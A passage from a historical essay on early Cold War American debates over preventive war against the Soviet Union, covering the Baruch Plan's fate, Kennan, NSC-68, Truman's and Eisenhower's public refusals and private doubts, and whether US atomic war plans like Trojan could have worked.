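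The Americans may also have missed a chance to shift the talks from the Security Council's veto to the everyday powers of inspectors, which mattered more for detecting violations. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed that the control body take decisions by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Baruch had resigned by then, but the American delegation kept to his position and did not find out which cases the Soviets meant.

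The punishments would also have fallen unevenly. Baruch never said that the penalty would be an atomic attack, but he set no upper limit on it, and his team accepted that enforcement might mean war. Until the last stage, only the United States would have had atomic bombs. A Soviet Union caught violating the treaty could have faced an atomic attack approved by a majority of American allies, while nobody could have threatened the United States with one. If every country had completed the stages, that difference would have disappeared, and any war of enforcement would have begun with conventional weapons, as in Ruritania.

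### The vote

On 30 December 1946 the Commission voted 10–0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report based largely on the American proposals. It sent the report to the Security Council on 31 December, which is probably why some accounts place the vote in the Council and the Department of Energy gives the later date.

The Council never approved the plan. In March 1947 it sent the question back to the Commission. The Soviet Union voted against the Commission's second report that September, and in the summer of 1948 it vetoed a Council resolution approving all of the Commission's work. The General Assembly then endorsed the majority plan, which the United States supported, by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but it had no power to put the plan or its inspections into effect.

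### Three meanings of "imposed"

People who call the Baruch Plan an imposed settlement may mean that the Americans drafted it alone, that its stages were unequal, or that they backed it with force.

The Americans drafted the plan alone. Wu found that Acheson's committee and the consultants said very little about what Moscow might accept. Governments often open negotiations that way, though, and Gromyko's proposal was also the work of one side. But the Americans changed little afterwards, and that counts against them. Baruch had offered his speech as a basis for discussion, but it became a final position. Summerscales reports that Oppenheimer later called it "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". Oppenheimer thought Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of the reason for the failure, but he also blamed his own government for leaving the matter to a UN committee instead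 of approaching the Soviet leaders directly. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the administration had lost whatever hope it once had for international control by the middle of 1946, which may explain why nobody pressed for changes.

The charge that its stages were unequal fits the plan best. For an unknown number of years the Soviet Union would have had no bomb, no uranium supply of its own and fewer secrets, while the United States kept its arsenal. Any order of stages would have favoured one side, and the American order did end with both countries disarmed and an agency checking them. But the United States could have offered dates for the stages, or a halt to bomb production while the Authority did its survey, and it offered neither.

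The charge of force is mostly wrong for the treaty Baruch proposed. He wanted force against members that broke the rules, not against countries that declined to join. The United States did have atomic bombs, and its navy tested two of them at Bikini that July while the Commission was meeting. But Truman never threatened Moscow with war for refusing the treaty, and the United States kept talking for almost three years after the refusal. Russell's ultimatum would have made the same text an imposed settlement.

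## Why two presidents refused preventive war

Truman never turned the Baruch Plan into an ultimatum, and neither he nor Eisenhower, who succeeded him in January 1953, attacked the Soviet Union. Both rejected preventive war in public, but each wrote privately about something close to it. Truman did so in 1952, when the Korean War was deadlocked, and Eisenhower in 1953, a month after the Soviet Union tested its first hydrogen device.

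### Kennan's case for patience

Kennan made the best-known argument for waiting in "The Sources of Soviet Conduct", published in *Foreign Affairs* in July 1947 under the name "X". He agreed with the supporters of an attack that the Soviet government would stay hostile, but he thought its leaders were in no hurry. They believed that capitalism would eventually collapse, so they had no reason to gamble with what they already held. If they met firm resistance in one place, they would stop or retreat and try somewhere else. Kennan thought they would give way to superior force more readily than Napoleon or Hitler, but that a single defeat would not discourage them.

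He also warned that public threats could backfire, because a government might be unable to yield to one without humiliation, even when yielding was sensible. Foreign demands therefore had to leave Moscow a way to comply without losing much prestige. Russell proposed announcing that the West would go to war if Russia did not join its alliance, which would have left Moscow no such way.

Kennan then asked his readers to suppose that the West could contain Soviet power for ten to fifteen years. The Soviet population was exhausted, the economy was uneven, and nobody knew how the country would replace Stalin. He thought steady pressure might lead to "either the breakup or the gradual mellowing of Soviet power".

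This changes the earlier comparison between attacking and waiting because it limits how long the danger lasts. With the invented losses used before, an attack was worth it only if the chance of a later war was above 20 per cent. A yearly risk of about 1.5 per cent would reach that level over fifteen years. But the Soviet Union lasted until 1991, and over 44 years a yearly risk of about 0.5 per cent is enough. Kennan was right that the Soviet system could break up without a war, but he expected this decades too early, and his critics could fairly have said that each extra decade added to the risk of war.

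Kennan had been less patient a few months before the article appeared, when he told Air Force officers that about ten good atomic hits could practically cripple Russia's capacity to make war without great loss of life. He took a very different view at the 1948 briefing on plans to bomb Soviet cities.

Trachtenberg (1999), in *Making Grand Strategy*, argues that Kennan misunderstood the Soviet leaders. Kennan attributed their talk of foreign enemies to the needs of a dictatorship at home, but Trachtenberg thinks their fear of Germany was real and legitimate, and that Kennan's theory encouraged Americans to build barriers when they could have explored a settlement. He also doubts that Kennan's article, which explained why the United States did not need to fight for Eastern Europe, had much effect on policy. In his account, Byrnes had already chosen not to fight for the region two years earlier,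 at the Potsdam Conference in 1945, when he accepted that the Soviets would dominate the areas their armies occupied and decided to keep them out of the rest.

### NSC-68 on a surprise attack

The Soviet atomic test led officials to reconsider preventive war. On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered a review of American aims in peace and war. Paul Nitze, who had succeeded Kennan as head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, led the review, and Truman received its report, NSC-68, on 7 April. NSC-68 compared four courses: continuing as before, isolation, war, and a rapid build-up of American and allied strength.

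NSC 68, written by Nitze's team, presented the arguments for war fairly. Some supporters said that the Soviet Union was already at war with the free world and held back its armies only for convenience. Others said that democracies would make the necessary effort only in a war. NSC 68 called this second argument powerful in the light of history but rejected it.

NSC 68 argued that atomic bombing alone would probably not make Moscow surrender or keep its armies out of Western Europe. It added that, even if the attack went well, Americans would probably support the war, but the shock of being responsible for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive". Many would doubt that the war was just, or that their government had honestly tried every reasonable route to a peaceful settlement. These doubts would be more common abroad, particularly in Western Europe, and particularly if the Soviet army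 had occupied it in the meantime. That would make it hard to build a satisfactory international order after the war, and victory would bring the United States little closer to winning the ideological conflict.

NSC 68 ruled out preventive war but allowed pre-emptive attack. The United States could strike first only to counter a blow that was "on its way or about to be delivered".

These objections are weaker against an ultimatum than against a surprise attack. A government that had made an offer, waited for an answer and given warning could say that it had tried to settle the matter peacefully. Someone who wanted to reject both policies therefore also needed Kennan's argument, which is stronger against an ultimatum because only an ultimatum requires Moscow to accept humiliation.

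Trachtenberg points out that NSC-68 aimed to roll back Soviet power through "calculated and gradual coercion", with an American military advantage so large that Moscow would retreat without a fight. Nitze later wrote of accepting greater risks of general war to get a satisfactory settlement. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, his team wanted a fundamental change in the Soviet system, but thought it would be cheaper and more effective if it came from within. If war came, they opposed demanding unconditional surrender or subjugating the Russians, because this would unite the people behind the regime. They did not work out what the United States would be fighting for. Nitze took up that question in another paper, NSC-79, but never finished it.

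NSC-68 was top secret and stayed secret until 1975, but Nitze and his colleagues wrote it with the public in mind. Nitze hoped Truman would publish it to win support for a much larger defence budget, and said in 1953 that only one per cent of its information really needed protection. Its secrecy therefore does not make it especially good evidence of what officials believed, though they may have meant everything they wrote about morality.

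### The public refusals

Truman rejected preventive war in a broadcast on 1 September 1950, a week after Matthews, his Secretary of the Navy, had spoken in Boston. He said that the country did not believe in "aggressive or preventive war", which he called the weapon of dictators and not of free democratic countries. The Wanganui Chronicle's *No War Unless Russia Wills* (1950) reported the statement in New Zealand three days later, so his reassurance reached at least some readers abroad.

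In the same speech (Truman Library, 1950), Truman said the 1930s had shown that appeasing dictators was the sure road to world war. Russell and Churchill had drawn on the same years to argue for confronting Stalin before he was ready. Truman used them to justify fighting in Korea, where an attack had already happened. For him, the lesson was to resist aggression promptly, which did not require predicting it.

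Truman gave his fullest explanation for refusing preventive war in his farewell address on 15 January 1953. He said that impatient people sometimes wrote to ask why he did not issue an ultimatum, make all-out war and drop the atomic bomb. "We are not made that way," he answered, adding that Americans were a moral people who could not choose to violate the principles they were trying to defend.

Eisenhower rejected preventive war at a press conference on 11 August 1954. He said he had first heard the term in Hitler's early days, and that if it meant anything, it meant a quick police action to avoid a cataclysm later. He argued that hydrogen bombs had made this impossible, because a war that left several cities in ruins and many thousands of people dead and mangled would itself be the cataclysm. He said he did not believe there was such a thing as preventive war and would not listen seriously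 to anyone who proposed it.

A reporter then asked Eisenhower whether his reasons were only military. He replied that there were all sorts of reasons against preventive war, "moral and political and everything else", but that he saw no use in going into them because the idea was so unthinkable in current conditions.

The refusal became written policy in January 1955, when Eisenhower approved NSC 5501, a statement of basic security policy. It said that the United States and its allies must reject "the concept of preventive war or acts intended to provoke war". Rejecting provocation was as important as rejecting preventive war, because a study group under the Joint Chiefs had suggested in 1954 that the country deliberately bring on a war, which it might have done without firing the first shot.

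Eisenhower had not promised to wait for an atomic attack before using atomic weapons. A White House (1954) memorandum of 8 December records his view that if American forces were to stay in Europe, the United States had to remain free to use such weapons first when those forces were under threat. This policy applied to a war that someone else had started or was about to start, so it is compatible with NSC 5501.

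### The private doubts

A year before his farewell address, Truman had imagined sending the ultimatum himself. In a note dated 27 January 1952, now at the Truman Library (1952), he complained that the Chinese had used ceasefire talks in Korea to resupply their troops. He wrote that the "proper approach now" would be to give Moscow ten days' notice that the United States would blockade the Chinese coast and destroy every military base in Manchuria. Any further interference would lead the United States to eliminate whatever ports or cities it needed to. Moscow could avoid this by stopping its supplies to China and getting the Chinese army out of Korea.

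Truman grew angrier as the note went on, and also demanded that the Soviet Union free Poland, Romania, Hungary and the Baltic states. He wrote that this meant "all out war", and that Moscow, St. Petersburg, Peking, Shanghai and other cities would be eliminated, along with every manufacturing plant in China and the Soviet Union. In a second note, in May, he imagined telling the Communists at the truce talks to accept his terms or be completely destroyed.

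There is no sign that Truman sent either note or based an order on it. He often wrote furious letters and then put them away. The public knew nothing of the January note until the *New York Times* and the *Houston Chronicle* printed it in August 1980 (Marcy 1980, *Truman and nuclear war*).

The January note began with a war already under way, and Truman could have described bombing Manchuria as part of it. The demand about Eastern Europe cannot be explained that way, because a war to free Poland would have been a war of choice against a country with atomic bombs. The terms resemble those Churchill had suggested to the American ambassador in 1948. Truman did not mention international control of atomic energy.

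Other private remarks by Truman support his public position. In July 1948 he told Lilienthal, who by then chaired the American Atomic Energy Commission, that the bomb was not an ordinary military weapon, because it wiped out women, children and unarmed people. The Berlin blockade was under way, the United States still had its atomic monopoly, and some of his officials wanted the military to control the bombs. Truman refused. Although he daydreamed about using the bomb on his enemies, he seems to have acted on his loathing of it.

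Eisenhower's document is cooler, and for that reason more disturbing. In September 1953 John Foster Dulles, his Secretary of State, suggested a spectacular effort to relax world tensions. Eisenhower replied in a memorandum dated 8 September, which sets out an argument in steps:

1. If the Soviet leaders understood these weapons and still refused any honest effort at international control, Americans had to assume that they were thinking of using them aggressively.
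2. The United States would then have to be ready at every moment to do the enemy more damage than it could expect to suffer.
3. If that contest went on indefinitely, the cost would drive the country either to war or to some form of dictatorial government.
4. The government would therefore have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it "to initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate".

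In the third step, Eisenhower also considered the harm that successful deterrence could do, which the earlier supporters of an attack had mostly left out when they compared deaths now with deaths later. He reasoned that even if the later war never came, preparing for it forever might destroy the free society that the preparations were meant to protect. Robert Cutler, his national security adviser, also feared that the existing policy would wreck the economy and civil liberties and eventually provoke the free world into war out of frustration.

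But Eisenhower wrote only that the question would have to be considered. The first step in the argument is also weak, because a government might refuse inspection out of secrecy or to deter an attack, and the Soviet government had both motives. Within days of writing the memorandum, he proposed that the two countries give some of their atomic material to a common pool for peaceful use, an idea that became his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December. He may have written the passage about war to show Dulles why the country badly needed a cheaper policy that it could keep up for decades.

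In the summer of 1953, three teams of officials and officers in Project Solarium each argued to Eisenhower for a different strategy towards the Soviet Union. One team was assigned to argue for rolling back Soviet power even at a "substantial risk of general war". The National Security Council heard the teams in person in mid-July, and *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary* (Lay, 1953) provided summaries for it to discuss two weeks later, on 30 July. While listening to the teams, Eisenhower pencilled a comment that global war as a defence of freedom was "almost" a contradiction in terms. General Andrew Goodpaster, who worked on the project, said years later that Eisenhower had opposed rollback from the start.

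NSC 162/2, the policy that came out of this in October, also left the subject open. The State Department wanted a flat prohibition on aggressive action involving force against Soviet bloc territory. Eisenhower sided with the Pentagon, which wanted to keep its options, and said he would rather remove the paragraph. But the document's description of Soviet strategy gave no reason to hurry into war. Much as Kennan had, the National Security Council described that strategy as deeply hostile but flexible, with room for delays and retreats.

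In a public speech in January 1954, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Massive Retaliation*, Dulles said that the Soviet Communists planned for "an entire historical era" and that Americans should do the same. His famous threat of massive retaliation, made in the same speech, was part of a plan for a long wait.

Even so, during a discussion of the growing Soviet threat that June, Eisenhower asked the National Security Council whether the United States should now get ready to fight the Soviet Union. He added that he had raised the question more than once and had never meant it as a joke. In July, the South Korean president Syngman Rhee urged him towards war with the Communists, and Eisenhower told him that atomic war would destroy civilisation. Seven weeks after the council discussion, he told reporters that he would not listen seriously to anyone who talked about preventive war.

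Eisenhower probably wanted his advisers to face the conclusion of their own reasoning. If they believed that time was against the United States and that deterrence would fail, they should either recommend war or stop talking as though time was running out. But he kept raising the question, so he had not ruled out preventive war as completely as he told the press he had.

### Morality, law and democracy

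Truman and Eisenhower gave several reasons at once, and these would not all have led to the same decision in every situation.

The moral objection to preventive war was that an attack would kill huge numbers of people who had done nothing to Americans. This objection was vulnerable to the supporters' claim that waiting would kill more, which Truman did not try to refute. When he said that Americans were not made that way, he was refusing to equate killings they would certainly commit with killings that someone else might commit later.

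Church bodies supported this objection. In Amsterdam in 1948, the first assembly of the World Council of Churches declared that war as a method of settling disputes was incompatible with the teaching of Christ. In 1950 a commission of the American Federal Council of Churches, under the Episcopal bishop Angus Dun, accepted that atomic retaliation could be justified if an enemy used such weapons first, which ruled out starting an atomic war. Later that year Edmund Walsh, a Jesuit at Georgetown University, went somewhat further. He defended pre-emption, much as NSC-68 had, when the government had sound reason to believe that an attack was about to come. Neither his position nor the commission's would have supported a president who attacked a country because of what it might do years later.

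International law was also a reason not to start a preventive war. The UN Charter allowed countries to defend themselves against armed attack, and an atomic programme was not an armed attack. In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal, which included an American judge, had rejected the German defence that the invasion of Norway was a preventive measure. Truman began his case for the Korean War by appealing to the rule of law, and a preventive war would have made it very hard for him to keep using that argument. Still, these documents discuss law mostly as part of America's reputation. NSC-68 considers whether people would think the war just, but does not analyse whether it would be legal.

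When Truman called preventive war a weapon of dictators, he was making a claim about both democratic procedure and national character. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and a public debate there would have warned Moscow. A president could have kept the surprise only by acting alone or by getting authority in advance, as the Bikini board had wanted. On national character, the supporters of an attack had a reply. *What Are We Waiting For* relates that Matthews told his Boston audience that the American patriots had themselves begun a war with the mother country, and had been "aggressors for freedom". He made clever use of the occasion, but the colonists were rebelling against a government that ruled them, which is very different from bombing a foreign country.

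In his memorandum, Eisenhower reasoned that concern for American democracy, an argument against preventive war, could also be a reason to consider it if endless mobilisation led to dictatorship. He responded by trying to make mobilisation cheaper.

Public opinion did not push the presidents towards an attack. When pollsters asked in the early 1950s whether the United States should go to war with Russia at once, only a small minority said yes. These polls are a poor guide to how Americans would have reacted once a war had begun, and NSC-68 predicted that they would rally at first and later have doubts. But a president who wanted to prepare the public for an attack would have faced a large majority opposed to it, and the reaction to Matthews's speech showed how much trouble even one such attempt could cause.

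### Allies and armies

The allied objection was partly moral. The Soviet army could march into Western Europe but not into the United States, so an American president who started a war would be sacrificing other people's countries. Those countries also provided bases, and their governments would have had good reason to refuse them. According to NSC-68, the political damage would come after the war, when the United States would need the cooperation of people who had lived through an occupation that Washington had brought on them.

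Military doubts mattered in both administrations, but the reasons for them changed. In the late 1940s officials worried that the United States had too few bombs to win quickly, and by 1954 they worried about Soviet nuclear retaliation. The second worry was permanent, but the first would fade as the American stockpile grew, so anyone who opposed an attack solely because the stockpile was small should have favoured one once it was large. Nitze strongly wanted the larger forces but still did not recommend using them to start a war.

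Another problem was what to do after a victory. At the end of the Solarium presentations in July 1953, Eisenhower remarked that the only thing worse than losing a global war was winning one.

### Which reason decided

Historians disagree about how much weight to give to principle. Russell Buhite and Christopher Hamel's 1990 article "War for Peace" traces the discussion of preventive war from 1945 to 1955 and treats it as a serious option that Americans inside and outside government considered. Because so many people considered it, it is harder to say that the idea was simply unthinkable.

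Trachtenberg's "A Wasting Asset" (1988–89) centres on the nuclear balance. He argues that American leaders knew their advantage was temporary, and that this affected the risks they were willing to run between 1949 and 1954. His later essay suggests how the timing may have worked against an aggressive policy. When officials were most alarmed, in 1950, the United States was too weak to press the Soviet Union hard. Rearmament took about two years, and by then Truman was about to leave office. Eisenhower cut military spending, Dulles opposed the more aggressive ideas, and by the end of 1954 the policy was essentially defensive. He is explaining why the United States gave up on rollback, but the same timing would have discouraged a preventive war.

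Scott Silverstone takes nearly the opposite view in *Preventive War and American Democracy* (2007). He thinks Americans in the early Cold War shared a belief that attacking without an imminent threat was plain aggression, and that this belief decisively affected policy. He contrasts that period with 2003, when the inhibition had largely gone and the George W. Bush administration attacked Iraq. Trachtenberg argued in a 2007 article that preventive reasoning had played a larger part in earlier American policy than critics of the Iraq war supposed.

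Gentile falls somewhere between them. He thinks the ideal of never striking first and uncertainty about what would justify preventive war kept it from becoming official policy. But he warns against trusting Truman's memoirs, where Truman wrote that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." In Gentile's view, Truman was projecting the later idea of deterrence onto years when the military was planning to win a war.

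Public statements are weak evidence for Silverstone's position, because presidents would have condemned preventive war in public whatever their real reasons for refusing it, including a shortage of bombers. The secret records are better evidence, but in Eisenhower's case they support the position less than it needs. Eisenhower kept asking his advisers whether it was time to start a preventive war, and a man held back mainly by a moral rule would not have done that.

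Military strength alone also does not explain the refusals well. The American advantage was probably more usable in 1952 and 1953, when both presidents wrote their most warlike private notes, than it had been during the atomic monopoly. If a lack of strength had been the main thing holding them back, one of them should have moved closer to acting. Instead, Truman filed his ultimatum away, and Eisenhower proposed an atomic pool.

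Truman's most important reason was probably moral. He gave it privately to Lilienthal as well as in his speeches, and he held to it during the atomic monopoly, when the Soviet Union could not have bombed an American city in reply. Nobody can be sure, though, because the military shortages of those years meant that he never had to refuse a war his advisers said would be quick and easy.

Eisenhower seems to have been moved more by the scale of the destruction. He acknowledged moral and political objections but did not think he needed them, because a war with hydrogen bombs would cause the destruction it was meant to prevent. That argument was much stronger in 1954 than it would have been in 1946.

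## Could an attack have worked?

Those who wanted to attack or threaten the Soviet Union assumed that American atomic bombs could defeat it. The officers who had to plan such a campaign were less sure. During the American atomic monopoly, they had few bombs, few aircraft that could carry them and little idea where many of the important targets were. They also expected the Soviet army to take most of Western Europe even if the bombs destroyed Soviet cities.

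### Few bombs, and none of them ready

The United States had about 11 atomic bombs at the end of 1946 and about 32 a year later, according to the *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002* by NRDC, an American environmental group. Some accounts give lower figures, such as the 13 bombs in 1947 and 50 in 1948 listed in Weapons and Warfare's *The US Strategy for Nuclear War* (2017). The two sets probably agree, because the year-end figure of 32 is almost exactly halfway between 13 and 50, which suggests that the lower figures are mid-year counts. The government released official numbers for these years only in 1993, according to Norris's *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013).

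The table gives the NRDC figures beside Soviet estimates from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, which the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP posted. From 1951, the American totals include smaller battlefield weapons.

| End of year | American bombs | Soviet bombs |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 6 | 0 |
| 1946 | 11 | 0 |
| 1947 | 32 | 0 |
| 1948 | 110 | 0 |
| 1949 | 235 | 1 |
| 1950 | 369 | 5 |
| 1951 | 640 | 25 |
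| 1952 | 1,005 | 50 |
| 1953 | 1,436 | 120 |
| 1954 | 2,063 | 150 |

In the early years the United States could have used fewer bombs than these numbers suggest. When the Atomic Energy Commission reported to Truman in April 1947, it probably had parts for only about seven bombs. None had been put together, and the armed forces had no teams to assemble them. Someone present when Truman learned the state of the stockpile remembered that he "looked grim and gray", according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). Planners thought they would need about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union, and the United States did not have that many until 1951.

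The type of bomb in stock in 1948 took a crew of 39 more than two days to assemble, and only the largest bombers could carry it, as Njolstad explains in *In Search of Superiority* (1994). B-29s had to be modified first. Fandom, a wiki, lists 46 such aircraft built during and after the war, and 19 more later. Until the Korean War, civilians in the Atomic Energy Commission held all the bombs, and would have started assembling them and moving them to air bases only on the president's order. Truman also kept the exact size of the stockpile from his military planners. Njolstad blames this secrecy for several plans that had far more targets than there were bombs.

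### Pincher, Broiler and Trojan

Planners for the Joint Chiefs wrote a series of war plans in these years. The Soviet Union starts the war in all of them, so none was a plan for preventive war. But the plans show what American officers thought bombing could achieve and how they expected the Soviet army to respond.

The first plan, Pincher, dates from the spring of 1946. The planners counted 51 Soviet divisions in Germany and Austria and 152 more in reserve at home (Schnabel 1996, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1945-1947*). They thought the Soviet attackers would outnumber American, British and French troops by at least three to one and could reach the Channel ports in their first drive. The Americans would leave Germany as fast as possible while bombers flying from Britain, Egypt and India attacked Soviet industry. According to Gentile, the planners chose much the same targets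 as in Germany and Japan, including transport, oil, tanks and ball bearings. They thought the most critical ones were around Moscow and in the Caucasus, but they knew too little about the country to go into detail (*The Early War Plans*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

Broiler was a plan for fighting with the forces available in 1948. Gentile says the Joint Chiefs approved it in November 1947. Condit (1996) says in the official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1947-1949*, that they approved an outline in March 1948, and he follows the paperwork more closely. The planners accepted that they would lose Western Europe and the Middle East early on and could not start retaking any of that territory on the ground for ten months. In the meantime they would send bombers with atomic weapons from Britain, Okinawa and either Egypt or Karachi. Their main aim was still to destroy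 industry, but Gentile writes that they saw civilian suffering as a bonus.

Admiral Louis Denfeld, the chief of naval operations, objected to a revised version of Broiler that April. He told the other chiefs that the bombers would have to fly at extreme range against heavy opposition. If they failed, he warned, the United States would lose so much territory and so many allies that victory would become extremely uncertain. Denfeld had an interest in objecting because the Navy was competing with the Air Force for money, but that does not make him wrong. Nobody had yet studied whether the bombers would get through.

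In January 1949 the Joint Chiefs approved the war plan Trojan, which assigned 133 atomic bombs to 70 cities, including eight bombs to Moscow and seven to Leningrad. The first 20 to 25 would fall by the ninth day of the war. The Joint Chiefs calculated that the stockpile and two months of new production would supply enough bombs, but the campaign would also have needed enough people to assemble them. The Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's long-range bomber force, planned to finish the bombing in about 30 days. A crew took more than two days to assemble a bomb, so it could assemble at most 15 in that time. The campaign therefore needed at least nine crews, or about 350 trained people.

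### The Harmon Report

Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, did not believe that air power alone could win a war. In October 1948 he asked the Joint Chiefs whether the bombers could reach their targets and what the bombing would do to the Soviet war effort, including the will to fight. The chiefs gave the first question to the Air Force and the second to six officers from the three services, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the Air Force.

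*Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, which Harmon, Rice and four colleagues submitted in May 1949, covered only Trojan's opening atomic attacks. They assumed that every bomb would reach its target area, because the chances of delivery were outside their remit, and that half the bombs would land within 3,000 feet of the aiming point.

Even with those assumptions, they did not expect the attack to win the war. They thought Soviet industry would temporarily lose 30 to 40 per cent of its capacity. Oil refining would be hit especially hard, and high-grade aviation fuel would quickly run short. Of the 28 million people in the seventy cities, as many as 2.7 million would die and another 4 million would be casualties.

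Harmon and colleagues did not expect the Soviet government to surrender or to lose control of the population. They thought most people would see the bombing as confirming Soviet propaganda about foreign powers, and would unite and become more willing to fight. A minority might hope for liberation. They also expected the shock to create a psychological crisis, which the Western allies could exploit if they moved fast enough.

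The Soviet army could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. It would then slow as fuel and equipment ran short, but the committee could not say when, mainly because that depended on how much the Soviets had stockpiled before the war.

The six officers still supported atomic bombing. They thought it was the only way to do serious damage quickly, called the advantages of using it early "transcending", and wanted the country to be able to deliver as many bombs as possible. But they were judging atomic bombing as one part of a long war, while many supporters of preventive war hoped it would make a long war unnecessary.

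The Joint Chiefs broadly agreed with the report, but called its psychological conclusions informed opinions on a subject that nobody could evaluate firmly, which seems fair. However, the committee was considering a war that the Soviet Union had started. Soviet citizens would probably have been angrier about the bombing if their country had attacked nobody, so the conclusion about Soviet will applies even more strongly to a preventive war.

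The planners of Offtackle, the next war plan, assumed that atomic bombing would not defeat the Soviet Union, according to Holloway. Under the plan, which the chiefs approved in December 1949, American troops could not return to Western Europe for about two years, and the return would require some 41 divisions. Holloway finds, from fragmentary evidence, that Soviet planners in 1950 expected much the same war. They thought the American atomic offensive would fail to defeat them while their own armies pushed the West out of Europe and the Middle East.

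### Would the bombers get through?

General Vandenberg replied for the Air Force in December 1948 that the offensive could go ahead as planned. He argued that Soviet anti-aircraft guns were ineffective above 25,000 feet, that the Soviet Union had hardly any all-weather fighters, and that its radar would give too little warning. Denfeld replied that Vandenberg was relying on assumptions "not supported by known facts", because there was so little reliable intelligence. The chiefs could not agree, and in February 1949 they sent both views to the Secretary of Defense.

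The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, a new Pentagon office of officers and scientists, took up the question in its first study, WSEG-1, finished in early 1950. Rocky Flats Facts' *America's Plans for War Against the Soviet Union, 1945-1950* summarises the study as finding that the armed forces could not carry out the full plan and had almost no useful intelligence about the Soviet Union. Secrecy at home made planning harder, because the Atomic Energy Commission believed the law prevented it from telling the military how many bombs there were, or even their physical characteristics, which determined which aircraft could carry them.

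The Air Force knew about some of its problems. At a commanders' conference in April 1950, a briefing on the Strategic Air Command's war plan included time for the command's "major deficiencies" at the request of its chief, General Curtis LeMay (Montgomery, 1950, *Commanders Conference*).

A rough calculation shows how much the size of the stockpile mattered. Trojan called for 133 bombs on 70 cities, or 1.9 per city. At that rate, the 32 bombs in stock at the end of 1947 would have covered 17 cities if every one had arrived. If only 70 per cent had arrived, a figure assumed here for illustration, about 22 bombs would have hit 12 cities. Harmon's committee expected 133 bombs to reduce Soviet industry by 30 to 40 per cent. In proportion, 22 would have reduced it by 5 to 7 per cent, or somewhat more if the planners had picked the best targets first.

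By the same calculation, the United States could have covered about 40 cities and 17 to 23 per cent of Soviet industry at the end of 1948. Covering all 70 cities would have taken a stock of 190 bombs. The United States reached that number at about the time of the first Soviet test, so by this reckoning it could not have carried out Trojan in full until its atomic monopoly was ending.

### Three aims for an attack

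People who wanted to use force had different aims. Laurence wanted to destroy the Soviet atomic plants, and Burnham wanted to defeat the Soviet Union for good. Russell wanted international control, which would have required inspectors inside the country for decades.

To destroy the atomic programme, American crews needed to know where it was. In July 1946 the Joint Chiefs told Truman that adequate intelligence from inside the Soviet Union was "one of the most vital prerequisites to our future security", and that they could not get it while the Soviet government restricted travel. The main plutonium works was in a closed town in the Urals, and the bomb designers worked in another closed town, Sarov, a few hundred kilometres east of Moscow. Anderson's claim that he could break up the Soviet atomic bases in a week depended on a list of targets that he almost certainly did not have. Trojan's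 planners mainly targeted ordinary industry. Njolstad reports that American planners made destroying Soviet nuclear forces a separate task and their first priority only after the Soviet test of 1949.

Bombing might still have delayed the Soviet bomb. An important atomic laboratory was in Moscow, and the programme depended on the rest of the economy for electricity, metals and chemicals. If Trojan had gone as well as Harmon's committee assumed, the delay could have been several years. But the same government would probably still have been in power and could have started again.

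American forecasts also made an early attack seem less urgent. In July 1949, a few weeks before the Soviet test, the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for one. Anyone who believed in 1948 that the test was that far off had a good military reason to wait, because the Soviet Union had no bombs and an American attack in 1952 with a thousand bombs looked much more promising than one in 1948 with fewer than a hundred. The forecast was wrong by about four years. According to Holloway, the Soviet government's own target date was 20 months before the actual test. If the programme had kept to that schedule, an attack meant to prevent the first bomb would have had to come by the end of 1947.

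Defeating the Soviet state would have required a much larger war. A 1948 mobilisation plan called for 80 army divisions after two years of fighting. The Munitions Board, which checked whether industry could support such plans, found that by then the country would be 4.2 million people short. Supporters of an attack had one good answer, which was that the United States would have gone on making atomic bombs throughout the war, while the Soviet Union could hardly have touched American factories. The Americans would therefore probably have won, but only after the Soviets had occupied Western Europe and another invasion had freed it.

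The third aim, lasting inspection, got the least planning. In November 1948 the National Security Council told the Joint Chiefs that they did not need to prepare to occupy or govern Soviet territory. Yet the American consultants of 1946 had doubted that inspection alone could work even in countries that agreed to it. A beaten Soviet government that still ran its own territory could have signed a treaty and hidden an atomic plant in the Urals. Sleeper's team planned how to control the country after a war, but only long after the American atomic monopoly had ended.

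Later attacks also suggest that bombing is better at delaying a nuclear programme than at ending it. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. Iraq then began a larger and more secret effort to enrich uranium, and the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in a 2011 article, "Revisiting Osirak", that the attack had led Saddam Hussein to commit himself to a weapons programme. United Nations inspectors dismantled that programme after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and for months afterwards the International Atomic Energy Agency could not verify what had happened to Iran's highly enriched uranium. In both cases the attackers knew where the main plants were, while American planners in 1948 had far more destructive bombs but much worse information about their targets.

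### From 1950 to 1954

The military balance changed a good deal after the monopoly ended. By the end of 1952 the United States had about a thousand bombs. Even if only half had reached their targets, that would have been almost four times as many as in Trojan. Some were also about ten times as powerful as the bombs of 1948. The United States also had smaller atomic weapons for use against troops, so for the first time it might have been able to stop the Soviet army as well as bomb the cities behind it. Defeating the Soviet state mainly by bombing, which Harmon's committee had thought impossible in 1949, was plausible by 1953.

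But by then the Soviet Union could hit back. By the table's estimates, an American attack that destroyed 90 per cent of the Soviet bombs before they could be used would have left five at the end of 1952 and twelve a year later. London and Paris were much easier for Soviet bombers to reach than New York, but American cities were also becoming a concern. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, National Security Affairs* includes a report by a National Security Council subcommittee on how much direct injury the Soviet Union could do to the United States up to July 1955.

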